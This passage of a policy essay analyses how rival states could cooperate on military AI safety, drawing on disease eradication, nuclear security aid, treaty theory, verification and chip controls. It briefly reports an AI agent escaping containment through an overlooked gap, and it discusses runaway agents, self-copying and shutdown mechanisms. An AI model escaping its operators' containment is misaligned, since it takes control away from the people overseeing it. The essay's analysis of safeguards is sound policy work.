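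Barrett gives two very different benefit-cost ratios for smallpox eradication. His 2007 article puts the global return above 400 to 1, while his 2003 paper, using the World Health Organization's own history of the campaign, puts it at about 90 to 1 without saying which costs it counts. The ratios probably differ because they use different costs and discount rates. If the savings of about $1.35 billion a year continue forever, they are worth $45 billion at a discount rate of 3% a year, which is 459 times the $98 million of international assistance. At a discount rate of 5%, the same savings are worth about 90 times the full $298 million spent. The first ratio therefore measures the return on foreign aid, and the second probably measures the return on all spending. The second calculation is a reconstruction, but either ratio is exceptionally high for a public investment.

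Donors act for their own benefit rather than the world's, so it is fairer to compare what they gave with what they saved. *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game* estimates that industrialised countries avoided about $350 million a year in vaccination costs. At that rate, it took them less than four months to recover everything donors had given. The United States, the largest donor, recovers its contribution every 26 days, based on the figures in Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*.

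Global Policy, summarising Barrett, gives two reasons why the smallpox campaign was short of money. Each rich country expected another to pay, and no lobby pressed any government to make the campaign a priority. Barrett's 2003 paper adds that the earlier failure to eradicate malaria had made governments sceptical, but notes that contributions stayed small even after the campaign had shown that smallpox could be beaten. Military AI would start from a worse position. Several careful states would again each prefer that another paid for B's improvement, and any lobby that formed around aid to a rival's armed forces would probably oppose it.

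The form of the aid mattered as well as the amount. Donors supplied vaccine, kits for collecting specimens and a new forked needle that made vaccination easier. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* quotes Donald Henderson, who led the campaign, saying that with few exceptions the endemic countries spent little more on eradication than they had been spending on control. Modest outside help made better use of health staff who had been achieving very little. This is close to the case of state D, because the endemic countries wanted the result and the aid made their own spending go further instead of replacing it.

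### When the last places refuse

Polio has been harder to eradicate. The effort began in 1988 and was supposed to take 12 years. *Challenges to global measles eradication* reported that it was nearing the end of its third decade and that cost overruns had made donors wary of supporting measles eradication too.

Eradicating polio was difficult partly because some local leaders blocked vaccination. In 2003 several states in northern Nigeria suspended it because of rumours that the vaccine caused infertility, and the virus spread from there to about twenty countries that had been free of it. In 2012 Taliban commanders in north-west Pakistan banned vaccinators until American drone strikes stopped. Pakistanis had reason to be suspicious, because the CIA had run a sham hepatitis vaccination drive the year before while looking for Osama bin Laden. By 2020 wild polio was endemic only in Pakistan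 and Afghanistan.

Extra money doesn't help a place that refuses the vaccine. The Nigerian polio vaccine boycott ended in 2004 after the authorities in Kano, the largest of the boycotting states, obtained vaccine from Indonesia, a Muslim-majority country. They had objected less to the vaccine than to where it came from. A defence ministry would have much stronger grounds to object to safety software from its main adversary.

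### Securing a rival's nuclear weapons

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, whose governments had little money to guard them. A law sponsored by the American senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its budget on securing and dismantling the former Soviet arsenal, and Congress renewed the funding for years. The money paid for secure railway wagons, storage containers, fences, systems for tracking nuclear material, and the destruction of missiles and silos. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent all their warheads to Russia.

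Most of this aid was equipment and contracted work. The United States did not share warhead designs, and Russia kept Americans out of its most sensitive weapons plants. Like the smallpox countries, Russia in the 1990s wanted the result but could not pay for it. By 2013 it was richer and on worse terms with the United States, and it let the main agreement lapse.

Sharing control technology is more delicate than paying for fences. A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, recount this from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study, *Keep your enemies safer*, and give two reasons why it was possible.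 Both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing an accidental war, and early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away secrets about the weapons. Later locks sat deeper inside the warhead, so explaining them fully would have revealed much more about the weapon.

China and Pakistan did not get the same help. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), circumstances tended to favour sharing in both cases, but American experts had no history of working with Chinese and Pakistani experts like the one they had with Soviet experts. American policymakers also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could raise the total risk. After 2001 Washington gave Pakistan ordinary security help, such as training and detection equipment. Pakistani officials worried that American technology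 inside their warheads might contain a hidden switch to disable them.

Cooperation with China did develop in other nuclear fields. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes joint work on nuclear science, nuclear power and the safety and security of civil facilities. China came late to all of these and was eager to learn. In 2016 the two governments opened a training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, although experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026. Specialists can evidently stay on good terms when official relations worsen, but this does not replace cooperation between governments.

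### Which AI safety methods a state could give away

Locks on nuclear weapons made them harder to misuse without making them more powerful, but few AI safety methods improve safety without also improving capabilities. Bucknall and colleagues list four dangers in working on AI safety with a rival: the work may advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets in other fields, or give either side a chance to plant something harmful, such as a backdoor in shared software.

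They judged two areas, verification methods and shared protocols, easier than the rest. Verification methods let one party confirm another's claim, such as how much computing power it used to train a model, and research on them seldom improves the models themselves. Shared protocols are mostly written versions of what everyone already knows. They rated shared infrastructure and evaluation as riskier. A computing cluster built for safety research can train other models too, and joint testing may give a rival privileged access to the systems under test.

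RAND reached a similar view from the American side and described how particular safety methods could also serve other purposes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, can teach a model to follow any set of values. A test of an agent's hacking ability could also help train agents to hack better. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has in a few cases suggested more efficient designs, which would especially help developers with little computing power. RAND advised staying mainly with non-technical topics such as risk-management rules, thresholds for concern and incident reporting. China could also help the United States with incident reporting, because all three of China's existing regulations on AI systems required some form of it.

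Blomquist and colleagues also tried to sort safety work by whether it can be separated from capability. They judged that shutdown mechanisms, access controls, monitoring tools and incident-response plans can be, and that technical alignment research and reliability improvements cannot. They are less consistent about interpretability, describing it in one place as a possible route to riskier applications and in another as credibly separable from capability. The table applies these judgements to a state fielding AI systems. The military consequences it lists are inferences.

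| What a careful state might share | What it could prevent | What else the recipient might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown mechanisms and access controls | A runaway agent that nobody can stop | Very little |
| Incident reports | The same fault recurring in another country | Knowledge of the giver's weak points |
| Standards for protecting model weights | Theft, and some escapes | Protection against the giver's own spies |
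| Tests of hacking ability | Fielding an agent without knowing what it can do | A yardstick for training better hackers |
| Alignment training methods | Agents that exceed their mission | More useful agents for any mission |
| Interpretability tools | Hidden faults that ordinary tests miss | Ideas for more efficient models |

The A and B example gives a rough limit on how much leakage A should accept. Suppose the help that moves B from 3 to 4 also strengthens B's armed forces, which benefits B by 2 and harms A by 2. A still gains 1, and B also gains 1, so the leak replaces the cash payment. If the leak harms A by more than 3, A should refuse to help. The leak is probably close to zero for shutdown mechanisms but could be very large for alignment methods. This is unfortunate because the UK AISI investigation traced part of the incident it examined to a failure of alignment.

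RAND mentions the counterargument that Chinese researchers will work out most of these methods anyway, so withholding them only causes delay. It answers that even a few months' lead could matter if progress becomes much faster. The value of a lead depends largely on the method. A few months' lead in alignment may be valuable to a government that fears its rival's AI agents, but withholding shutdown mechanisms for a few months leaves everyone, including the leader, exposed during that time.

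Much of this help is already free. The UK institute's testing software, Inspect, is open to anyone, and the international network of AI safety institutes used it for a joint testing exercise alongside a Singaporean tool. A careless armed force could download such software today. If it does not, the likely reason is that it has too few people who know how to use the software on classified systems, or that it does not want to use it. Visiting experts could help with the shortage of skills but could do little about unwillingness.

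The recipient may also distrust the gift, as Pakistan did. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing shared verification tools in the open and paying rewards to anyone who finds a flaw, which would make sabotage harder to hide. Blomquist and colleagues suggest using trusted intermediaries. They think countries with advanced AI that are outside any rivalry could take the lead, though the states with the most advanced AI are currently rivals. Indonesia did something similar in the Nigerian vaccine dispute by supplying vaccine that the objectors would accept. Classified military systems are harder to help with, because a ministry might refuse all outside access. Most existing cooperation has little to do with defence. American and Chinese researchers publish together more than researchers from any other two countries, but Bucknall and colleagues found much less contact on AI between the two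 governments.

### Whether a safer state fields more

The main objection to such help is that it may encourage recipients to take more risks. RAND compares this to seatbelts and brakes, which may let a driver go faster. An armed force that receives good containment tools might put AI agents into roles it had previously thought too dangerous. Washington had the same worry about helping Pakistan put locks on its nuclear weapons.

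Whether safety aid lowers total risk depends on how many more systems the recipient runs in response. Suppose a state runs two dangerous systems, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 2%. If aid halves the risk of each system and the state still runs two, the total falls to about 1%. If the state responds by running four, the total returns to about 2%, and if it runs six, the total rises to about 3%, which is higher than before the aid.

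Which of these happens depends on why the state stops at two. Let p be the chance that one system causes a catastrophe and L the loss the state would suffer. Suppose the first system is worth V to it, the second V/2 and the nth V/n. The state adds systems until the next one is worth no more than the loss it risks, pL. It therefore stops at about n = V/(pL), so its total risk, n × p, is about V/L, which doesn't depend on p. Halving p doubles the number of systems and leaves the total risk unchanged, while the rival has a larger force.

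That is the balanced case. If the value of each extra system falls faster, as V/n², halving p raises the number of systems by about 41% and lowers the total risk by about 29%. If it falls more slowly, as V/√n, halving p quadruples the number and doubles the total risk. These formulas are only illustrations, but they show that the objection is strongest for systems an army can always use more of, such as cyber agents, since copies cost little and there is always another network to attack. A country needs only one or two systems for nuclear warning, so making them more reliable cannot increase their number much, though it could tempt leaders to rely on them with less human checking.

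The calculation also assumes that fear of catastrophe holds the state back. A government that hardly believes in the danger fields as many systems as its budget and factories allow, so making them safer will not lead it to field more. If the government used the aid, extra fielding would offset almost none of the reduction in risk. But such a government has little reason to use precautions that slow its systems down. Faster fielding is a more serious worry with a state that already takes the risk seriously.

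The kind of help also matters. Alignment methods and reliability improvements encourage wider use of an agent by making it more useful to its commander. A shutdown mechanism adds little to an agent's ability in battle, though it may still encourage use by reassuring a nervous minister. Incident reports encourage caution instead. If news of another country's near miss raises a state's estimate of the risk from 3% to 10%, the military edge needed to tempt it into carelessness in the advantage game rises from 1 to 8.

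A rival may suspect that alarming reports are an attempt to slow it down. It has more reason to believe a state that admits an embarrassing failure of its own, because the admission hurts that state. Armed forces are reluctant to publish such failures for the same reason. A careful state that wants to give stronger tools could ask the recipient to limit its number of systems in return, but that requires a verifiable agreement.

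## Minimum standards, and states that refuse them

Careful states can also try to raise the lowest safety level through a treaty that sets a minimum for every member. Suppose four states like A agree to reach level 5, while a fifth fielding state stays outside at level 2. Under the weakest-link rule, the world's safety level is 2. Each member pays 25 for its precautions and receives protection worth 20, a net loss of 5. If it dropped to level 2, it would have a net gain of 16, so each member has an incentive to abandon the treaty.

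### Whom an agreement has to bind

An ordinary treaty binds only the states that ratify it. In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett accepted this for summation goods such as a stable climate, where partial membership still helps. He thought a treaty might be the wrong instrument for weakest-link goods, which often need every country. One of his examples is drug resistance. If doctors in one country prescribe antibiotics carelessly, resistant strains can develop there and spread everywhere.

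For military AI, "every country" means every state that fields it, plus any state training a model that could escape. But a state that fields none today may do so in five years, and its first dangerous system could undo the agreement unless the state has already joined.

How much one state's refusal matters depends on how the risks combine. Suppose ten states each have a separate 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, and nine of them sign a treaty that cuts their own risk to 1%. The total risk falls from 65% to about 18%. If the risks instead all come from one shared flaw, the total is 10% with or without the treaty, because the tenth state is still exposed to that flaw. A treaty among willing states is therefore worth having when failures are separate, but it is nearly worthless in the pure weakest-link case.

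The World Health Organization instead uses an opt-out rule, under which regulations adopted by its assembly bind all members except those that explicitly reject them. Barrett suggested that the weakest-link nature of some disease policies may explain this. The rule binds governments that are slow or indifferent, but a determined government can still refuse, as the United States did in July 2025 when it rejected amendments to the health regulations.

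Accepting a minimum standard may also achieve little if it doesn't cover the threat that arises. When the respiratory disease SARS broke out in China, the international health regulations then in force required states to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. China was bound by them but had no legal duty to report SARS.

Among world bodies, only the UN Security Council has a comparable power over armed forces. It can impose obligations on all states without their consent, as it did in 2004 when it required them to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. But any of its five permanent members can veto such a decision, and those members include the states most likely to field dangerous military AI.

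### Waiting until everyone has joined

A treaty can spare its members the risk of acting alone by taking effect only once all the necessary states have ratified it. In the example of the two testing programmes, a state had to be more than 75% confident that the other would test before testing made sense. If the treaty starts only when both have ratified, a state that ratifies gains 1 if the other does too and loses nothing if the other does not. Ratifying is the better choice even for a state that distrusts its rival, provided each can see whether the other is complying.

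Caparrós, Blanco and Finus (2025), in *Institution formation in weakest-link games*, tested a similar device in the laboratory. Players could form a group that existed only if every member confirmed it and that made decisions unanimously. In the version that Caparrós and Finus (2020) describe in *The Corona-Pandemic*, each member proposed an effort level and the lowest proposal applied to all. This raised effort, though not to the best level. No member of such a group has to take more care than the others, but an outsider can still lower the result.

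Delaying an agreement until every required state joins also gives each of those states a veto. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. Thirty years later, the United States, China, India, Pakistan and several others still have not. Most of these holdouts have nonetheless stopped testing, so an agreement may influence states even if it never takes effect.

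The treaty fails in a prisoner's dilemma. In the advantage game with a military edge of 9, both states would sign, because each would rather both were careful than both careless. But once the treaty is in force, each still gains by secretly being careless. A state that puts the risk from carelessness below 2% would not sign at all.

### Coordination and enforcement

Barrett's *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation* (2016) observes that treaties often only urge states to serve the common interest, sometimes make members punish free riders, and in a few cases coordinate what states do. Coordination is the easiest to sustain. For example, pilots and air traffic controllers on international routes follow common language rules, and an airline that ignored them would mainly endanger its own planes.

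Enforcement is harder, and in Barrett's account it gets harder as membership grows. If the United States and Canada agree to clean up the Great Lakes, either can respond to a breach by polluting again, and would be better off doing so. With many countries, members lose more by reducing their own efforts to punish one defector, so the threat stops being credible. Other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change after the United States declined to ratify it. Barrett (1998) argued that cooperation is limited by how well a treaty deters free riders, whether or not states feel bound by their promises.

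Military rivalry changes this in one respect. In the advantage game, a careful state does better by becoming careless once its rival has, so its threat to do so if the rival cheats is believable. But if it carries out the threat, the whole world lives with the lower level of safety.

### Paying states to join

Payments between countries can sustain treaties that Caparrós and Finus found would otherwise break down. They call a treaty stable if its members together produce enough to give each member at least what it would get by leaving. They proved that when countries differ and can pay one another, there is always at least one stable treaty that improves on having none. Their payment rule gives each member what it would get by leaving, plus a share of whatever is left over.

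In a hypothetical example of this method, states A, B and C gain 10, 6 and 2 per unit of global safety. Without a treaty, all three choose C's preferred level of 1. The best joint level is 3, but C's payoff there is −3 instead of 1, so C needs a payment of at least 4. If A left, B and C would choose level 2 and A would get 16. A gets 21 at level 3, so it will pay up to 5. The treaty holds, with A paying C between 4 and 5. B pays nothing, because A and C would choose level 3 even if B left.

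If B is instead identical to A, the best joint level rises to about 3.7, and C needs a payment of about 7.1 to accept it. A and B each know that if one left the treaty, the other would still pay C to reach 3. Neither will therefore contribute more than about 2.2, which together is less than C needs, so the three-state treaty collapses. A smaller treaty survives, in which one of them pays C while the other stays outside and gets the same safety without paying.

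In these results, treaties are generally most stable when one country wants far more safety than the rest and the others want similar, modest amounts. In one example, four countries would choose levels of 8, 8.3, 8.3 and 9.1 if left alone. A treaty among all four is stable because the keenest country gains about 2.5 from keeping it together, while the other three need only about 1.2 in compensation. A treaty among only the three less keen countries is unstable, whereas with summation goods smaller treaties are usually easier to sustain.

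The drawback is that the four-country treaty in the same example raises the countries' combined net gain by less than half of 1%. Caparrós and Finus found that gains tend to be small when the differences between countries make a treaty stable, and large when the differences make it unstable.

They found their results encouraging for COVID-19, where a few rich countries could pay many poorer ones to control outbreaks. The theory probably fits military AI less well. The state that wants the least safety may be a great power that sees an advantage in speed, and nobody can pay the United States or China enough to change its decision. Compensation would have to take another form, such as a limit on a weapon that the reluctant state fears. If several great powers all want high safety from smaller states, they resemble the two keen states above, each waiting for another to pay.

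### A line that nobody can locate

A known danger line can help enforce a treaty. In the climate experiment described earlier, six players with €40 each had to pay a total of €120 into a fund to be sure of keeping the rest of their money. Barrett worked out what a treaty would do in that game. If all six join, each pays €20 and keeps €20. If one leaves, the best plan for the other five is to pay a total of €84 and leave the sixth to pay the remaining €36. The sixth pays because it would do no better if the group fell short, and it keeps €4. Nobody gains by leaving and no member has to punish anyone, so Barrett says that "nature herself enforces" such an agreement.

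This no longer works if nobody knows where the line is, because each country is again tempted to cut a little. Barrett found one partial exception, in which the line could lie anywhere in a range that ends abruptly. Countries might then agree to go right to the safe end of the range, but only in very limited circumstances.

Nobody knows how many months of testing make a cyber agent safe, so if governments agreed on a set amount, states would be tempted to cut it slightly. Governments can instead ban acts that a state either commits or does not, such as letting software order a nuclear launch or letting an agent copy itself to machines outside its operators' control. Breaches of such a ban are easier to recognise and harder to excuse as minor. But the ban does not settle where the danger begins, so a state that thinks it is too strict still has a reason to break it secretly.

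Barrett's chapter similarly recommends that climate treaties set technologies instead of amounts. Once enough countries use a technology, others may want it too. International rules on oil pollution worked partly this way, as Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) note in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*. The rules set a technical standard for tankers, and coastal states could turn non-complying ships away from their ports. In the same way, a military alliance could refuse to connect its networks to any AI agent without an approved shutdown mechanism. That would pressure its members and countries that buy its equipment, but hardly affect its adversaries.

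### What one state can check in another

Arms control agreements have failed before because compliance was not checked. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which has no inspections, and went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. Some AI safety practices are much easier to check than others. The judgements in the table are inferences from how such systems work.

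| Safety practice | What an inspector could check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on large training runs | Power use, chips and logs at big data centres | Small or scattered clusters |
| Containment at a test site | Cables, filters and network traffic | Sites the state never declared |
| Human approval of strikes | Sealed records of past strikes | A software update that drops the step |
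| Months of testing before fielding | Test ranges and reports | Results on classified systems |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Procedures and exercises, if shown | Software that shapes the warning |

Most proposals concentrate on the top row. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check rules on large-scale AI, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. Much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been tested against serious attempts to defeat it.

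The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of the estimated figure for GPT-4 in 2023, and require monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 advanced chips.

These methods suit the risk of a model escaping, since very capable models have so far needed large data centres. They would miss a small program that sorts radar signals into attacks and false alarms, which needs few chips but could do as much harm. Cyber units are also hard to inspect, because showing an inspector their AI agents would reveal which flaws the agents exploit.

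Inspections of containment can also miss gaps. In September 2026, OpenAI's agent got out through a gap that the company had overlooked, and an inspector who confirmed that filters were in place could have missed it too. Continuous monitoring of traffic at the boundary would be more useful than a yearly visit, but more intrusive.

Heavier penalties can make up for weak inspection, up to a point. In the advantage game, a state with a careful rival gains a − 8 by cheating. If the chance of detection is d and the penalty is P, the state does better by complying once d × P exceeds that gain. With an edge of a = 20, the penalty has to be above 16 if inspectors catch three cheats in four, and above 48 if they catch one in four. Each state loses 100 in a global catastrophe, so poor inspection would require a penalty about half as bad as the catastrophe.

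### Trade penalties

An agreement can penalize states that refuse to join. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement that protects the ozone layer, bars its members from trading the chemicals it controls with non-members. Later amendments provided money to cover poorer countries' extra cost of complying. Together, the trade ban and the payments brought in almost every country.

Barrett and Dannenberg modelled a broader version, in which members of an agreement put tariffs on all goods from non-members. The economist William Nordhaus had proposed such a club for climate policy, assuming that outsiders would not retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg thought a promise not to retaliate would not be credible. When outsiders can retaliate with their own tariffs, the linked agreement is at best a coordination game and otherwise a prisoner's dilemma.

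Suppose there are five countries, each gains 3 by not contributing to the public good, and any two countries gain 1 each from free trade with each other. Under their formulas, a country joins only if all four others are already in. If free trade is worth 3 per partner instead, a country joins once three others are in. However valuable trade is, more than half of the other countries must be members before a country benefits from joining.

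In their experiment, some groups imposed the link as soon as any single player voted for it, while others needed a majority large enough to make joining worthwhile. Groups with the majority rule tried the link less often but coordinated better when they did, and they did better overall. This result favours negotiating a club before making threats.

Strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy, as Barrett (2008) warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*. A small country that depends on exports might well give up an untested weapon to keep its markets, but a great power can retaliate. When the United States raised tariffs on China in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers and arms makers need, and both sides then eased their measures. Neither government is likely to accept such losses over a rival's testing procedures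 that it cannot see.

### Denial of chips and models

Denying a careless state advanced chips can hold back its AI development without its consent. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, to slow China's military and AI industry. If a state has too few chips to train or run a dangerous model, its low standards matter less.

Zeng and colleagues argue that such controls may even weaken the technological lead of the countries that impose them and leave less room for cooperation. The commercial cost also makes the policy hard to sustain. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for a share of the revenue.

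Denying a state computing power may make the systems it still builds less safe, because its army may spend what it has on performance and skip the testing. In the race model by Roussel and colleagues, a laggard far behind the leader was also harder to restrain than a competitor equal to the leader. Denial does not prevent the use of models whose weights are already public.

Access to chips could work better as a reward. A supplier could sell chips on condition that the buyer accepts monitoring of their use, much as countries receive civilian nuclear technology in return for inspections. Careful states can withhold chips from outsiders, unlike global safety, and doing so hurts only the excluded states. This leverage weakens as an excluded state learns to make its own chips.

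### Threats to disable a project

The most drastic proposal is to threaten to sabotage the dangerous AI system itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that great powers are already in a position it calls mutual assured AI malfunction. In this position, a state that seeks dominance through superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, because they would be threatened whether it succeeded or lost control. Sabotage could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and end with bombing data centres. The paper advises governments to make these steps clear to one another and to build large data centres far from cities.

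Critics doubted that the threat would deter. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied that a government might not see the project in time and could not be sure that sabotage would work. Analysts at RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas this threat would require a government to strike first, perhaps on the territory of a nuclear power. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the trigger was too vague and might come too late. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered that nuclear deterrence has also lasted despite unclear red lines.

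A strike improves global safety only if it removes more risk than it creates. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and an attack on it has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war. If the attack has a 60% chance of stopping the project, the total risk falls to about 9%. If it has only a 40% chance, the total risk rises to about 11%. These numbers are invented, but the margin is thin for any project inside a nuclear-armed state, where an attack is most likely to escalate.

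The threat of sabotage also leaves most of the problem unsolved, because it suits a huge data centre that satellites can see but does nothing about a carelessly built warning system or a cyber agent that runs on ordinary servers. A government that fears sabotage has reason to hide and scatter its computers, which would make agreed inspections harder. Sabotage that disrupts a model's monitoring or containment could even cause the loss of control that the attacker feared.

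### What exists in December 2026

The binding laws on AI mostly leave out armed forces. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check whether a new weapon would break international law. China and Russia are parties, but the United States is not. The check concerns lawful use in war, so a weapon that is hard to switch off can still pass it.

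The understanding between Biden and Xi that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons is the only one of these instruments that comes from the two leading AI powers alone. Each government described it in its own account of their November 2024 meeting. It is not legally binding, provides for no inspections, and includes no other nuclear-armed state.

The American-led 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy comes closest to addressing loss of control. Its supporters say that states should be able to detect unintended behaviour in a fielded system and disengage or deactivate the system. The declaration is voluntary, and nearly 60 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The final version omits a passage on human control of nuclear weapons that was in the first.

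The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have lost support. At The Hague in 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, backed a general call to action. In Seoul in 2024, 61 countries supported a more detailed text that included human control over nuclear decisions, but China did not. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

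UN General Assembly resolutions attract far more support but are not binding. In December 2024, 159 states voted for a resolution on AI in the military domain, and Russia and North Korea voted against it. In late 2025, the United States joined Russia in opposing two others, one on autonomous weapons and one on AI in nuclear command.

The talks that could have led to binding law took place in Geneva, under the UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through the November 2026 conference. By the end, more than 100 states were pushing for new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries wanted a treaty within a year. The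 convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections.

The conference instead told diplomats to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may impose no legal duties. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks will continue until 2028. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) describes the outcome as a minimal consensus. Russia was not the only opponent of a binding treaty, as *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) also lists the United States and Israel.

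| Instrument | Main states outside or opposed | Binding? | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, 2024 | All other nuclear-armed states | No | Only the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Political declaration, 2023 | China, Russia | No | Covers detection and deactivation |
| REAIM declaration, 2026 | United States, China | No | Indirectly, through testing and risk assessment |
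| UN resolutions, 2024–2025 | Russia on all three, United States on two | No | Concern about human control |
| Geneva weapons talks | Russia, United States and Israel oppose binding rules | Not on autonomous weapons | Weapons that select targets, not cyber agents or warning software |

None of these instruments meets the requirements of a weakest-link agreement. The clearest text on deactivation does not include China or Russia, and the only bilateral text between the United States and China does not cover software that warns of an attack. In September 2025 a group of scientists and former leaders called on governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Their examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission. By early December governments had not agreed on any red lines.

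Drafting a treaty by consensus is itself a weakest-link problem, because the least willing government decides how strong the text can be. Unanimity helped in the laboratory groups, where all the players wanted the same outcome, but the states in Geneva disagreed about whether they wanted a rule at all.

When some states object to a treaty, the willing ones can write it elsewhere without them. They did so for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and both treaties led many countries to destroy their stocks. But Russia, China and the United States joined neither, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. An AI treaty without the great powers could set an example for states that field AI later and reduce the separate risks its members create. It would face the same pressure, though, as soon as a member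 felt threatened by a state outside it.
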